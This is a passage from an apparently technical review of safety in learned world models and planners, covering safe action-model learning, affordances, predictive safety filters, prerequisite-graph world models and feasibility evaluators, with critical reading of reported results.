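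Caution about preconditions can be dangerous. Suppose a kitchen robot has often turned off the stove, but never when there was smoke in the room. "No smoke" becomes one of its learned preconditions for turning off the stove, so the robot will not turn it off during a fire. Most records of ordinary work contain few emergencies, so a model learned from them will tend to rule out emergency measures when they are needed.

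### When the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that each action always has the same effects, that the records show every fact correctly, and that the agent starts with the right list of facts. Juba and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors. They are much harder to meet in a home kitchen. Juba, Stern and other researchers have since relaxed several of the assumptions, usually with drawbacks.

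Some actions have an effect only under certain conditions. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. Their method learns such effects safely if it is given n, the largest number of facts a condition can contain. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with n, and Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe method can avoid this. In a domain with 20 facts, going from n = 1 to n = 2 multiplies the main term of their bound by about 27, and going to n = 3 multiplies it by another 16. This matters because many hazards depend on conditions. For example, a microwave oven sparks if there is metal in it, and perhaps only if the metal has a certain shape and sits close to the wall.

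Quantities such as weight and temperature require a different rule. In *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*, Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues (2023) allow an action only at points between those where it has already worked. If the robot has lifted pots weighing 1 and 3 kilograms, it may lift one weighing 2 kilograms, but not one weighing 3.1. With several quantities, the allowed region is the convex hull of the observed points, which is the smallest region that contains them and the straight line between any two points in the region. This is safe if the real preconditions are linear inequalities, because the region where they hold also contains the line between any two of its points, and so contains the whole hull.

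Some preconditions cannot be learned both safely and efficiently from successful actions alone. Mordoch and Shperberg's paper gives x ≤ y as an example. For a robot pouring soup, x could be the amount of soup and y the size of the bowl. No method can both rule out every overflow and guarantee that it will allow nearly all harmless pours after a reasonable number of examples.

Le, Juba and Stern (2024) point out in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* that if the records never show whether a fact is true, the agent can't tell whether any action depends on it, so a safe model must forbid every action. They avoid this by assuming that the relevant facts are visible often enough, both before and after an action. If each fact is visible half the time, independently, it is visible at both points a quarter of the time, and their bound requires four times as many trajectories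 as it would if the facts were always visible.

When actions have random effects, certainty is no longer possible. *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* (Juba and Stern, 2022) presents a method that learns a range for the probability of each outcome and guarantees that, with high probability, the true values lie within those ranges. *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) covers cases where one random event changes many facts at once, as when a dropped tray breaks all the glasses on it. Its method allows an action only in states where the learned model of the outcomes is accurate.

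The assumption that the agent has the right list of facts is the hardest to drop. A real precondition may be missing from the list, like the oxygen a match needs to light, and then the learner can't keep it as a precondition. The partial-observability result doesn't help, because the agent has to know that a fact exists before it can refuse to act without it.

Several recent systems learn the facts themselves from images, but without the same guarantee. The system in *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) recovered relevant parts of the real action model in six visual planning domains, even when some images were missing or uninformative. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need labels for the actions the images show.

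A learned model can match all its training data and still produce plans that fail. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) learns preconditions and effects from images. In a simulated dinner-table task, its model matched every observed transition exactly, but its success rate fell as the plans got longer. Juba and colleagues had described an extreme case, in which a model with the right effects and no preconditions fits every successful trajectory, because successful trajectories never show an action failing.

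### Bounding the cost of mistakes

An agent acting in a messy environment may have to accept some errors. In *What can I do here?*, Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of affordances that allows for such errors and puts an upper bound on how much reward the agent loses because of them.

Their theory starts with intents. The intent of an action is the result it is supposed to have, written as a probability distribution over next states. To measure how far the real result is from the intended one, they use the total variation distance,

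d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(s′) − Q(s′)|,

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the robot intends to end up holding a cup and succeeds 90% of the time, the distance is 0.1. An action is an affordance in a given state if this distance is no more than a chosen threshold. The agent can then plan with a partial model, which covers only the affordances, and treat everything else as impossible.

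Khetarpal and colleagues first consider an agent that plans as if every action had exactly its intended result. Compared with the best possible policy, it loses at most

2εγR / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest reward for one step, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest total error, Σ |P(s′) − Q(s′)|, for any action in any state. Since this sum leaves out the factor of ½, it is 0.2 for the cup.

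The guarantee is weak unless the errors are tiny. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10 in total, and the bound on the loss is 180ε. For the robot that grasps the cup 90% of the time, the bound is 36, which is too large to be informative. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, actions would have to produce their intended results at least 99.7% of the time. This is a worst case, so an actual agent may do much better.

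The maximum also has to include actions that the agent leaves out of its model. Suppose the only way to reach a reward is a jump that usually fails. If the agent leaves out the jump because the jump is unreliable, it will never get the reward, even if its model of its other actions is perfect.

For an agent that learns its partial model from data, Khetarpal and colleagues prove a second bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

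2R / (1 − γ)² · (2γε + √(ln(2KN/δ) / 2n)).

Here K is the number of affordances, N is the number of policies that could turn out to be best, and n is the amount of data. With fewer affordances, K and N are smaller, so the agent needs less data to choose well among the remaining policies. But leaving out too many actions can rule out good plans.

This trade-off appeared in a simulated 19-by-19 maze where moves succeeded more often in some places than in others. With 25 to 200 training trajectories, the agent planned best using a medium-sized set of affordances. A larger set made its model inaccurate, and a smaller one left out useful moves. Larger sets worked better as the agent got more data.

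Khetarpal and colleagues also found that affordances could prevent a kind of hallucination. They trained models of a box with a wall across the middle, then tested them on a longer move than any in the training data. For a move into the wall, the ordinary model predicted that the agent would pass through it. The affordance-based system classified the move as infeasible, so it did not run its model on it. For an equally long move away from the wall, only one of five ordinary models predicted the result well, while all five affordance-based models made reasonable predictions.

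As with any planner, none of this limits harm unless the reward penalizes it. Khetarpal and colleagues distinguish what an agent can do from what it should do. For example, a coffee machine lets someone make coffee even when they have an upset stomach. The researchers suggest that future work could model the long-term side effects of actions that match none of the intents. This would help with failed attempts that a partial model leaves out, such as trying to open a locked cabinet and pulling it off the wall.

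### Putting hazards into the constraints

Control engineers call a plan "feasible" only if the machine can carry it out and it avoids specified hazards. In their version of model predictive control, every plan must satisfy a list of constraints. Some are limits on what the machine can do, such as the maximum force of a motor, and others rule out dangerous states, such as being within half a meter of a person. A plan that would hit someone is therefore infeasible, even if the machine could easily carry it out.

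The planner looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so it might follow a feasible plan into a position where no feasible plan is left. A planner has recursive feasibility if, whenever it has a feasible plan, it will also have one at the next step. The usual way to guarantee this is to make every plan end in a set of states where a known backup controller can keep the machine within its constraints indefinitely. For a cart, the backup controller could keep it parked.

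The proof reuses the old plan. Suppose the cart has a feasible plan of ten actions and carries out the first. The other nine, followed by one action from the backup controller, make a feasible ten-action plan from the new state. The planner may find a better plan, but it can always use this one.

The control theorists Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger used this idea in their predictive safety filter. Another controller, which can be a learned one with no guarantees of its own, proposes an action u. The filter then searches for a feasible plan whose first action, u₀, is as close as possible to u:

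minimize ‖u₀ − u‖, subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), with every state xₖ and action uₖ allowed, and the last state in the backup set.

If the proposed action can start such a plan, the filter doesn't change it. Otherwise, the filter changes the action as little as possible. If the search finds no such plan, the machine continues with the rest of its previous plan.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that simpler filters, which check only whether an action leads to a dangerous state at the next step, don't produce plans that stay safe throughout. For example, a cart might be moving at 2 meters per second toward a staircase 3 meters away. Its brakes can slow it by 1 meter per second every second, so it needs 2 meters to stop. A one-step filter would let it keep its speed for another second, because being 1 meter from the stairs isn't yet dangerous, but the cart would then be unable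 to stop in time. A predictive filter looks further ahead, so it would start braking immediately.

This guarantee also has demanding conditions. The model f must be accurate, or its errors must stay within a known limit that the planner allows for. Learned world models rarely come with such a limit. An engineer must also find a backup that works and describe the forbidden states, because the filter will let the cart roll down the stairs if nobody lists them as a hazard.

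Safe action models can provide part of what such a filter needs. Mordoch and colleagues, in their paper on conditional effects, give this as one reason for using the word "safe": if someone adds ordinary safety rules to the planner, the rules will also hold when the plan runs. This follows from the proof, because every state the agent reaches is one that the model predicted, so if no predicted state is forbidden, no actual one is either. The rules must use facts that the model tracks. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) gives the example of forbidding a robot to put any block on top of a fragile one, which works only if the model represents which blocks are fragile. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) explicitly separates feasibility from danger by calling a plan safe only if it is feasible and its total danger stays below a limit.

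The flu medicine shows what can happen without such a rule. Mordoch and colleagues write that a safe action model would never allow the medicine for a patient with the rare blood type, but their definition doesn't quite imply this. If the records include nobody with that blood type, the model rules out the medicine, because it can't predict the result. But once the records contain enough allergic reactions, the model can predict them correctly and may allow the medicine for these patients. A planner whose only goal is to cure the flu would then prescribe it.

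Adding a rule against allergic reactions fixes this, but it can also leave the planner with no plan. A predictive safety filter always keeps a backup plan for that case. Safe action-model learning has no equivalent, so if the planner finds nothing, the agent doesn't act. Doing nothing is fine when a robot is standing in front of a locked cabinet, but it could cause a fire if the robot has left oil heating on the stove.

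## Does tracking preconditions improve the imagined future?

The methods with proofs need a complete list of facts and reliable records of which ones hold. AGWM, the model behind the safety claim, does without proofs and instead learns to follow an agent's progress through a game, often from images alone. If this works, its rollouts should go wrong less often, because the model would track what the agent has already made possible at each imagined step. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in eight simulated environments and found large improvements in some and none in others.

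### How AGWM keeps track

Zhang and colleagues blame impossible predictions on correlations in the training data. When an action and a result often occur together, a standard world model tends to learn that the action causes the result regardless of the conditions.

To avoid this, AGWM looks for structure-changing events, steps that alter what the agent can do later, such as picking up a key. In the test environments, these events make up roughly 5% to 15% of steps.

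The model tracks the agent's progress in a prerequisite graph, a diagram with arrows from each milestone to the milestones it makes possible. In KeyDungeon, a small game that Zhang and colleagues built, the milestones are finding the key, picking it up, reaching the door, unlocking it and reaching the goal. Each milestone has one bit for whether the agent has achieved it and another for whether its prerequisites are met. The second set of bits is called the frontier mask. When the agent picks up the key, the mask's bit for unlocking the door turns on. Each of the four arrows also has a bit, which is on when the milestones at both ends are unlocked, so the whole graph is a string of 14 bits.

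At each imagined step, the model has a summary of the past hₜ, an action aₜ and the current graph gₜ, which a small network layer converts into 64 numbers, eₜ. An event classifier takes hₜ, aₜ and eₜ and estimates whether the action will cause a structure-changing event. A graph predictor takes the same inputs and produces a new graph, ĝₜ₊₁. The model then combines the old and new graphs bit by bit,

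gₜ₊₁ = gₜ OR ĝₜ₊₁,

so a bit that is on stays on. Finally, a decoder uses the updated graph to help predict what the agent will see.

In outline, the training loss is

L = L(prediction) + 1.0 × L(event) + 2.0 × L(graph).

The first term penalizes errors in the predicted observations, the second penalizes errors about events, and the third penalizes wrong bits in the graph. Because events are rare, a missed one counts five times as much as a false alarm. The correct graphs for training come from the game's internal state. During imagination, the model uses only the graph it predicts.

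### Whether the graph forbids anything

The graph informs the predictor but doesn't block impossible actions, although the safety claim suggests it does by describing an agent whose imagination is "constrained to feasible action sequences". The graph enters as 64 extra inputs, and training determines how much weight the network gives them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this when they explain why the decoder needs the graph too. Without that connection, they say, the graph becomes a passive input that the model can learn to ignore.

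Suppose the agent has no key and the model imagines it opening the door. Ideally, the classifier detects no event, the graph stays the same and the decoder draws a closed door. But if the classifier wrongly detects an event, nothing stops the rollout, and because of the OR rule, the model treats the door as unlocked for the rest of it. A planner searching for high scores would favor such a rollout.

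*VIDEAS* uses stricter precondition checks. An action counts as feasible only if every precondition holds, and in the simulations that produced the training data, the program predicted an action's effects only after the action had passed these checks. This filters out infeasible actions, but only as well as the precondition list and the checks allow.

AGWM's frontier would need some work before it could serve as a filter, because it consists of milestones, whereas a planner chooses individual actions. If an agent has the key but is standing across the room, "unlock the door" is on its frontier even though it can't unlock the door with its next action. The frontier is therefore looser than F(s), the set of actions whose preconditions hold in the current state.

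### Eight environments

Zhang and colleagues trained the models on 500 recorded expert games per environment and tested them on 100 to 200 others. They showed each model ten real steps, had it imagine the next eight, and measured the mean squared difference between prediction and reality. The baseline was the same kind of network without a graph. AGWM has at most 7% more parameters than the baseline, so size is unlikely to explain much of any difference in error.

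In the table, errors are in thousandths, averaged over the eight steps. Growth is the error at the eighth step divided by the error at the first.

| Environment | Baseline error | AGWM error | Baseline growth | AGWM growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeyDungeon | 10.6 | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Forage | 11.6 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Harvest | 263 | 21.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Relay | 621 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Cascade | 206 | 16.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
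| MiniHack | 1,496 | 1,021 | 73.7 | 5.5 |
| Crafter | 5.1 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Craftax | 0.004 | 0.089 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

AGWM did better than the baseline in six of the eight environments, but all the clear improvements were in the five that Zhang and colleagues built themselves. On Relay, one of those five, its error was about a hundredth of the baseline's. In the three that other researchers built, AGWM did worse on Crafter and Craftax, and its lead on MiniHack is uncertain because the baseline's error varied so much between runs (mean 1,496, standard deviation 1,117).

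Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how visible the events are. In Relay, the agent collects a chain of items. Each time it takes one, that item fades and the next lights up, changing a good part of the picture. Crafter, a survival game, has equally long chains of prerequisites, but making a tool there may change only a small icon. Even a model that tracked these changes perfectly would score little better on a measure that averages over every pixel. The same applies to many hazards, such as a metal spoon in a bowl or a stove knob turned to high, which cover very few pixels.

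The biggest improvements may also be partly due to a weak baseline. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a plain gray image would have an error of at most 250 on this scale. The baseline's errors on Harvest and Relay were higher than that. Harvest is Forage with two more items, yet the baseline's error is 23 times as large on Harvest, which looks more like a training failure than the effect of not knowing two prerequisites. Zhang and colleagues report three runs for each result but give no spread across runs for Forage, Harvest, Relay or Cascade.

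In Forage and Harvest, collecting one item doesn't unlock another. The graph only lists the items that are gone. This helps the model draw the right picture, but it has little to do with whether a plan is feasible.

### Errors that build up

According to Zhang and colleagues, tracking should help more as rollouts get longer. A model that is wrong about the available actions starts each new step from a false assumption, so its errors build up. In their MiniHack example, the agent has to drink a levitation potion to cross a strip of lava. The baseline's error grew 73.7-fold over eight steps, compared with 5.5-fold for AGWM.

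Nothing similar happened in the other environments. In KeyDungeon, AGWM's error grew faster than the baseline's, though it started much lower and stayed lower. In Crafter, the two models' errors grew at the same rate. In Forage, Harvest and Cascade, both models were more accurate at the eighth step than at the first.

The MiniHack figures are also inconsistent. The baseline's error at the eighth step is 17,565. Errors can't be negative, so the average over the eight steps must be at least an eighth of that, or 2,196, but the reported average is 1,496. Perhaps the per-step errors come from a single bad run and the average from all three. In that case, the 73.7 describes one run of a model whose results were very unstable.

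### How much of the improvement comes from tracking

In a further test on KeyDungeon, Zhang and colleagues took one trained AGWM and changed only the graph they gave it.

| Graph | Error |
|---|---|
| Baseline model, no graph | 9.19 |
| All zeros | 19.54 |
| Frozen at its starting state | 5.76 |
| Updated by the model's own predictions | 5.23 |
| Correct at every step | 4.95 |

With its graph frozen, AGWM achieves 87% of its improvement over the baseline, even though the graph doesn't change when the agent picks up the key. Updating the graph reduced the error by another 0.53, about one standard deviation across three runs. So most of the benefit on KeyDungeon doesn't come from tracking what has become possible. It may come from training, where AGWM, unlike the baseline, learns from the game's internal state as well as the pictures.

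The all-zero graph makes AGWM about twice as inaccurate as having no graph. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's training, which included no such graph. (The frozen graph isn't all zeros, since the first milestone is on the frontier from the start.) An experiment with new rules supports their explanation. Over eight steps, the error grew 1.12-fold with the correct graph for the new rules, 1.17-fold with an outdated graph that was wrong for those rules, 1.34-fold with the model's own predictions, and 6.06-fold with all zeros. Evidently the model needs a graph that looks like the ones it was trained on, and whether the graph is correct matters much less.

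AGWM's advantage on KeyDungeon disappeared as Zhang and colleagues increased the amount of training data. With a quarter of the data, AGWM's error was 14.9 and the baseline's was 16.6. With all the data, the errors were 12.4 and 12.3. AGWM's graph was 99.5% accurate by then, so it was tracking the prerequisites almost perfectly without predicting any better than the baseline. It's unclear why AGWM does so much worse here than in the main results, where its error was 5.6. The training sets may differ, since this experiment used at most 112 sequences and the main results come from 500 recorded games. An appendix note also distinguishes between a "prior" and a current architecture, so the numbers may not all describe the same model.

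Some evidence does suggest that a well-trained graph helps. On Craftax, Zhang and colleagues trained versions of AGWM with different weights on the graph term of the loss. With a weight of zero, graph accuracy was 46% and error grew 2.5-fold over a rollout. With a weight of 0.1, accuracy was 94% and error grew 2.0-fold. At weights of 0.5 and above, error grew about 1.6-fold. However, this experiment compares good graphs with bad ones, and in the main results the Craftax model without any graph had almost no growth in error.

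### Detecting events

AGWM's most impressive score is also on Craftax, where it detected structure-changing events with 98.6% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for the baseline. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an ordinary model's internal state is too small to hold a deep chain of prerequisites. Size is unlikely to be the problem, though, because that state consists of 512 numbers and the Craftax graph has only 60 bits.

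The two scores also come from different kinds of test. AGWM has a classifier that was trained alongside the rest of the model to detect events. The baseline has none, so Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe, which predicts events from a weighted sum of the numbers in the finished model. A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. The result shows that a model trained to detect events can do so, but the comparison probably understates how much information about events the baseline contains.

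On Crafter, AGWM detected no events. A simpler version, with the classifier but no graph, averaged 24%, mostly because one run reached 55%. The game itself is probably not what makes Crafter hard, since Craftax is a version of the same game with a slightly longer chain of prerequisites. But Crafter gives the model images, whereas Craftax gives it 1,345 numbers that directly encode the inventory and the map. AGWM works well on Craftax, where it doesn't have to work out what happened from images. A robot with a camera would have to do that, so its situation is closer to Crafter.

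AGWM and the baseline both scored 100% at predicting the graph's next state on Crafter. Both can score this well without detecting any events, presumably because the graph stays the same at nearly every step. A high average can therefore hide failures at the few steps where the graph changes.

AGWM detects events in new situations better than these results might suggest. After training on the first two tiers of tools in Craftax, it detected 88% of events in the last two. On KeyDungeon, it detected 91% with unfamiliar combinations of keys and doors. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the baseline on these tests. In every case, they supplied the graph's layout by hand, including the milestones and arrows for the tiers the model hadn't trained on. They list this as a limitation and suggest learning the layout from data.

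Language models might be able to write the preconditions. *VIDEAS* used one to extract preconditions from videos of robots at work, and human reviewers judged 132 of 135 sampled actions to have correct preconditions. The errors were mainly missing conditions. For example, the model listed holding the scouring pad as a precondition for putting it on a counter, but left out that the counter had to be within reach.

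### Abilities that cannot be lost

Zhang and colleagues define the problem as one where an action may become possible once its prerequisites are met, or impossible "when they are destroyed". Their OR rule covers only the first case, because the model can't switch a milestone off once it has switched it on.

They used the rule because, without it, the predictor sometimes switched off milestones that the agent had already reached, which produced graphs unlike any in the training data. On Craftax, this made the error grow about 136-fold over eight steps in versions of AGWM without the rule, compared with 1.1-fold with it. The results without the rule varied so much between runs that the size of the effect is very uncertain. In the same experiment, the baseline's error grew 51-fold, which is hard to reconcile with the main results, where it hardly grew.

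The rule suits games in which the agent only collects things. It is doubtful for MiniHack, which is built on NetHack, where levitation from a potion wears off. Drinking the potion switches on the milestone "lava can be crossed", and the model would leave it on after the levitation ended. A planner relying on that graph could send the agent into the lava. Eight-step rollouts are probably too short to expose the problem.

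In a kitchen, mistakes are often serious because they leave a robot unable to do something it could do before. A robot that drops the only key down the drain can no longer open the cabinet, and one that uses the last clean pot for something else can no longer cook the soup. To recognize in advance the irreversible steps that worried Zhang and colleagues, a model has to predict which actions will stop being possible. AGWM cannot represent this loss because of its OR rule.

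### What expert recordings leave out

Experts rarely try to open locked doors without a key, so the recorded games consist mostly of actions that worked. Both the training and the main test use such games. The test therefore measures how well the model predicts feasible sequences, but it provides little evidence about how often the model predicts success for an action that would fail, which is the error that motivated the model.

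Researchers have seen that error in robotics. *MiraBench* (2026), a test of world models for robots, describes an arm that tries and fails to lift a milk carton. Given the same attempt, a world model produced a flawless video of the carton being lifted, apparently because nearly all the attempts it had learned from had succeeded.

*VIDEAS* measured how much it helps to include failures in the training data. Its program created failures by taking a successful sequence and deleting a step that a later one depended on. If it deleted "open the cabinet", then "take the bowl" had to fail. These examples made up 2,400 of the 34,000 in the training set. In the test, models simulated 25 faulty robot programs with unmet preconditions and 25 sound ones. The best model judged 24 of the faulty programs correctly when trained on everything. When trained only on successes, it predicted success for many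 of the faulty programs and judged only 12 correctly, though it got 23 of the sound programs right either way. Two other models fell from 24 to 11 and from 24 to 7 on the faulty programs.

AGWM has some protection against this because its arrows come from a person who knows that the door needs a key. The part that turns the graph into a picture doesn't have that knowledge built in, and its training data may include no examples of an agent trying the door without a key.

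Expert data can also teach a model to ignore the action it is given. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, explain why. If experts in state s choose action a with probability π(a | s), then the next states in the recordings follow the average

T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da,

where T(s′ | s, a) is what action a really does. When experts nearly always do the same thing in a given state, a model can predict the recordings well by learning this average, without learning what any other action would do. To check for this, Nam and colleagues kept the state fixed, swapped in other actions, and measured how much the prediction changed. In all four of the environments they examined, it changed less where the experts' behavior was most uniform. A small change isn't necessarily wrong, since some actions really do make little difference.

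Zhang and colleagues report a similar measure, the distance between the model's predictions for actions that cause an event and actions that don't. On KeyDungeon, it is 1.64 for AGWM and 0.08 for the baseline, so AGWM clearly distinguishes between the two kinds of action. But the measure doesn't show whether either prediction is right. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (Gaggar, Berry and Murphey, 2026) makes this criticism of current tests in general, which measure how clear the predicted images are or whether the agent succeeds, but not whether the model is right about the actions the agent didn't take. Researchers could check this fairly easily in a simulated game by putting the agent at the door without a key, having it try the door in both the model and the game, and comparing the results.

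Zhang and colleagues measured prediction error, event detection, the accuracy of the graph and the distance between predictions. They don't report rewards, plans carried out or harm done, because no agent used the model to act. Better predictions might not have led to better actions anyway, as Hansen and Wang's planning test showed. In one task that Nam and colleagues studied, an agent moves between two rooms. When they gave the agent new routes to follow, the world models that learned from images predicted its movements more accurately than before, but planners using those models reached the goal less often.

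## Does rejecting impossible futures change what the agent does?

Several research groups, unlike Zhang and colleagues, have put feasibility filters into working agents and compared the agents' behavior with and without them. In small simulated worlds, the filtered agents mostly set themselves fewer impossible goals and finished more tasks. But a filter that makes mistakes can make a good planner perform badly, and MuZero plays chess and Go at superhuman strength even though it searches through impossible positions.

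### Waypoints in a field of lava

Zhao and colleagues tested their filter in a game on a small grid. The agent has to find a sword and a shield and then defeat a monster. The game ends if the agent steps into a square with lava or approaches the monster without both items. The density of the lava varies, but there is always a safe route to success.

Skipper, the main agent in the tests, plans with waypoints, which are states it might pass through. A generative model produces the waypoints, and Skipper estimates how far apart they are and how much reward it would collect between them. It then heads for the first waypoint on the path that looks best. A waypoint that doesn't exist can make a path look much shorter than any real one.

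About 3% of the imagined states could never occur in the game, including some in which lava surrounded the agent. Another 5% or so could occur, but the agent could no longer reach them, such as a state from before it picked up the sword. The generator learned from pairs of states in recorded games. It imagined significantly fewer unreachable states when the second state always came later in the game than when it could also come from earlier, because the agent cannot return to many past states. Both rates are low, but planners favor options that their models overrate, so a few impossible waypoints can spoil many plans.

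### Learning how long a trip takes

The filter is a small neural network that Zhao and colleagues call an evaluator. It takes the current state and a proposed target, and estimates how many steps the agent would need to get from one to the other. Let D(s, g) be the number of steps from state s to target g. Each time the agent moves from s to a new state s′, the evaluator adjusts its estimate:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g).

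If s′ is the target, D(s′, g) is 0. If the game ends in s′ without reaching the target, D(s′, g) is infinite. For a reachable target, the estimates settle at 1 for a state one step from the target, 2 for a state two steps away, and so on. For an impossible target, D(s′, g) is never 0, so every update pushes the estimates higher.

The number of steps can vary from one attempt to the next, so the evaluator outputs a histogram with 16 bins. The first 15 give the probabilities of arriving after exactly 1 to 15 steps, and the last covers everything else. Adding up the first τ bins gives the probability of arriving within τ steps, so the same evaluator can check a single imagined step or a more distant waypoint. However, the last bin doesn't distinguish a target 30 steps away from one the agent can never reach.

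The training data matter as much as the update rule. Agents usually learn about targets by hindsight. The training program takes a recorded game, picks a state that the agent reached, and treats it as if it had been the target. The training targets therefore never include states that could never occur, and rarely include states that can no longer be reached. When the generator proposes either kind of state, the evaluator's estimate is little better than a guess, and Zhao and colleagues argue that more training of the same kind won't fix this.

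They therefore added targets from the generator, including impossible ones, and targets from other recordings of the same game. Suppose the agent picked up the sword first in one recording and the shield first in another. Pairing a state in which it has only the sword with a target in which it has only the shield creates an impossible trip that neither recording contains. In the final mixture, 50% of the targets came from the same recording, 25% from other recordings and 25% from the generator. Nobody has to label the targets as possible or impossible, because the evaluator learns this from whether the agent ever reaches them.

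### Fewer impossible goals and more finished games

Zhao and colleagues trained each agent for 1.5 million steps on 50 versions of the game, on a 12-by-12 grid. They then tested it on 80 new versions, 20 at each of four lava densities, always starting it as far as possible from the monster and without either item. They repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds and reported the results as curves with 95% confidence intervals instead of exact figures.

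With the evaluator, Skipper headed for both kinds of impossible state significantly less often and won more of the new games. Results across different training mixtures support the explanation that avoiding these states led to the extra wins. Using more targets from the generator reduced how often Skipper headed for states that could never occur, and using more from other recordings reduced how often it headed for states that were out of reach. Heading for out-of-reach states was the more important error in this game, and Skipper won the most games with the mixture that did most to prevent it.

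A second agent, LEAP, plans a chain of up to three subgoals using the cross-entropy method, with 512 chains in each of ten rounds. One impossible subgoal spoils the chain. If each subgoal had an independent 8% chance of being impossible, 22% of three-subgoal chains would contain at least one, even before the search began to favor them. On the 12-by-12 grid, LEAP failed so often that the results were hard to interpret, so the researchers moved it to an 8-by-8 grid. There, LEAP planned fewer impossible subgoals and succeeded more often with the evaluator than without it.

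Some of that increase probably had a different cause. The version of LEAP that won the most games was the best at estimating distances to subgoals it could reach, and Zhao and colleagues think this explains its success. It was not the best at avoiding unreachable subgoals. Training an evaluator on more varied targets can improve an agent's estimates for possible plans as well as help it reject impossible ones.

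The evaluator made almost no difference in a more complex setting, Atari video games. Zhao and colleagues attached it to DreamerV2, an agent that trains its policy on imagined rollouts, and ran the agent for 100,000 steps of play. They suspect that the agent's internal representation of the game was still changing too much for the evaluator to adapt, but they didn't have the computing power for longer runs.

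This experiment also needed a rule for deciding when the agent had reached a target. On a grid, two states are either identical or not, but DreamerV2 represents a state as a long list of numbers that almost never repeats exactly. The researchers therefore counted two states as the same if their representations were close enough and the agent predicted similar rewards and values in both. A robot with a camera would need a similar rule, and a poor one could make the filter reject real states or accept imaginary ones.

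### Rejecting something possible

An evaluator can also make the opposite error and reject a state that the agent could reach. Zhao and colleagues warn that the agent may then turn to a riskier alternative. This error is especially likely on long trips. Lava ends many games early, so recordings are often short, and an evaluator trained within single recordings gets few examples of distant targets that the agent can reach. It may therefore reject a safe but roundabout route to the sword.

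The alternatives Zhao and colleagues have in mind are impossible states that the evaluator missed. But a reachable alternative can also be riskier, like the kitchen robot's bowl with the metal spoon in it.

Training on the generator's targets helped Skipper recognize states that could never occur, but it seemed to make Skipper's estimates for reachable states less accurate. The same kind of training greatly improved LEAP's estimates for reachable states, so the effect on these estimates is hard to predict.

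The effect of rejecting a target also depends on what the agent does next. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it can either generate new targets or explore more at random. Random exploration is a reasonable fallback in most video games but dangerous in a field of lava.

### Learning from places that do not exist

In background planning, an impossible state can mislead an agent that never sets out for it. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, explain how this happens in agents like Dyna. Such an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each real or imagined step, it moves the estimate toward

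r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If s′ is imaginary, the agent has never been there, and its estimate for s′ depends on arbitrary starting values or on whatever the network has picked up from similar states. Aminmansour and colleagues call this a hallucinated value.

The paper illustrates the problem with a grid world that has a border of unreachable squares. In most places, moving west shifts the agent one square west, so a neural network is likely to predict the same thing next to the border. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1, that γ is 0.9, and that every unvisited square starts with a value of 1. An agent five steps from the goal should value moving toward it at 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. But if the model predicts that the agent can step onto a border square, the agent will value that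 step at 0.9 and walk into the border. Each real bump lowers the estimate, but each imagined step raises it again, because the agent can't visit the border square to correct its value.

One remedy is to filter out the imaginary squares. According to Zhao and colleagues, Jafferjee and other members of the group showed in 2020 that Dyna does better when an oracle, a filter that perfectly separates real states from unreal ones, rejects updates that rely on unreal states. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the oracle with their learned evaluator. The agent ignored an update if the evaluator gave the imagined next state less than a 5% chance of being one step away. In the lava game, the agent's values came closer to the correct ones, and it did significantly better on the games it was training on.

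Aminmansour and colleagues found a remedy that needs no filter: they ran the model backward, from a real state to imagined states that might have come before it. The agent then updated the values of imagined states using the values of real ones, never the reverse. The model could still imagine impossible states, but the agent no longer relied on their values. Their agent coped with model errors that caused ordinary versions of Dyna to fail, in the world with the border and in three standard test environments.

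### A language model as the filter

A filter can come from a language model instead of an agent's own experience. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal and other researchers at Google DeepMind used one both to propose possible actions and to predict their results. The task was to move colored blocks close together on a table in a physics simulator. The planner ran only four simulations from each state, each up to ten actions deep, to find states with a reward of 10.

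The researchers compared this system with one in which the language model predicted results but the planner could try any action. With three blocks, they also tested a perfect filter, a program that listed exactly the possible actions. In the table, the search score is the average over the planner's imagined plans, and the reward is what the planner earned by acting in the simulator. All figures are averages over four runs, with standard deviations where the researchers give them.

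| Blocks | Measure | No filter | Language-model filter | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Search score | 0.0 | 3.75 | 5.0 |
| 3 | Steps to finish | More than 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | Search score | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.24 ± 0.09 | – |
| 5 | Reward | 0.79 ± 0.25 | 1.56 ± 0.45 | – |
| 7 | Search score | −0.01 ± 0.06 | 0.02 ± 0.12 | – |
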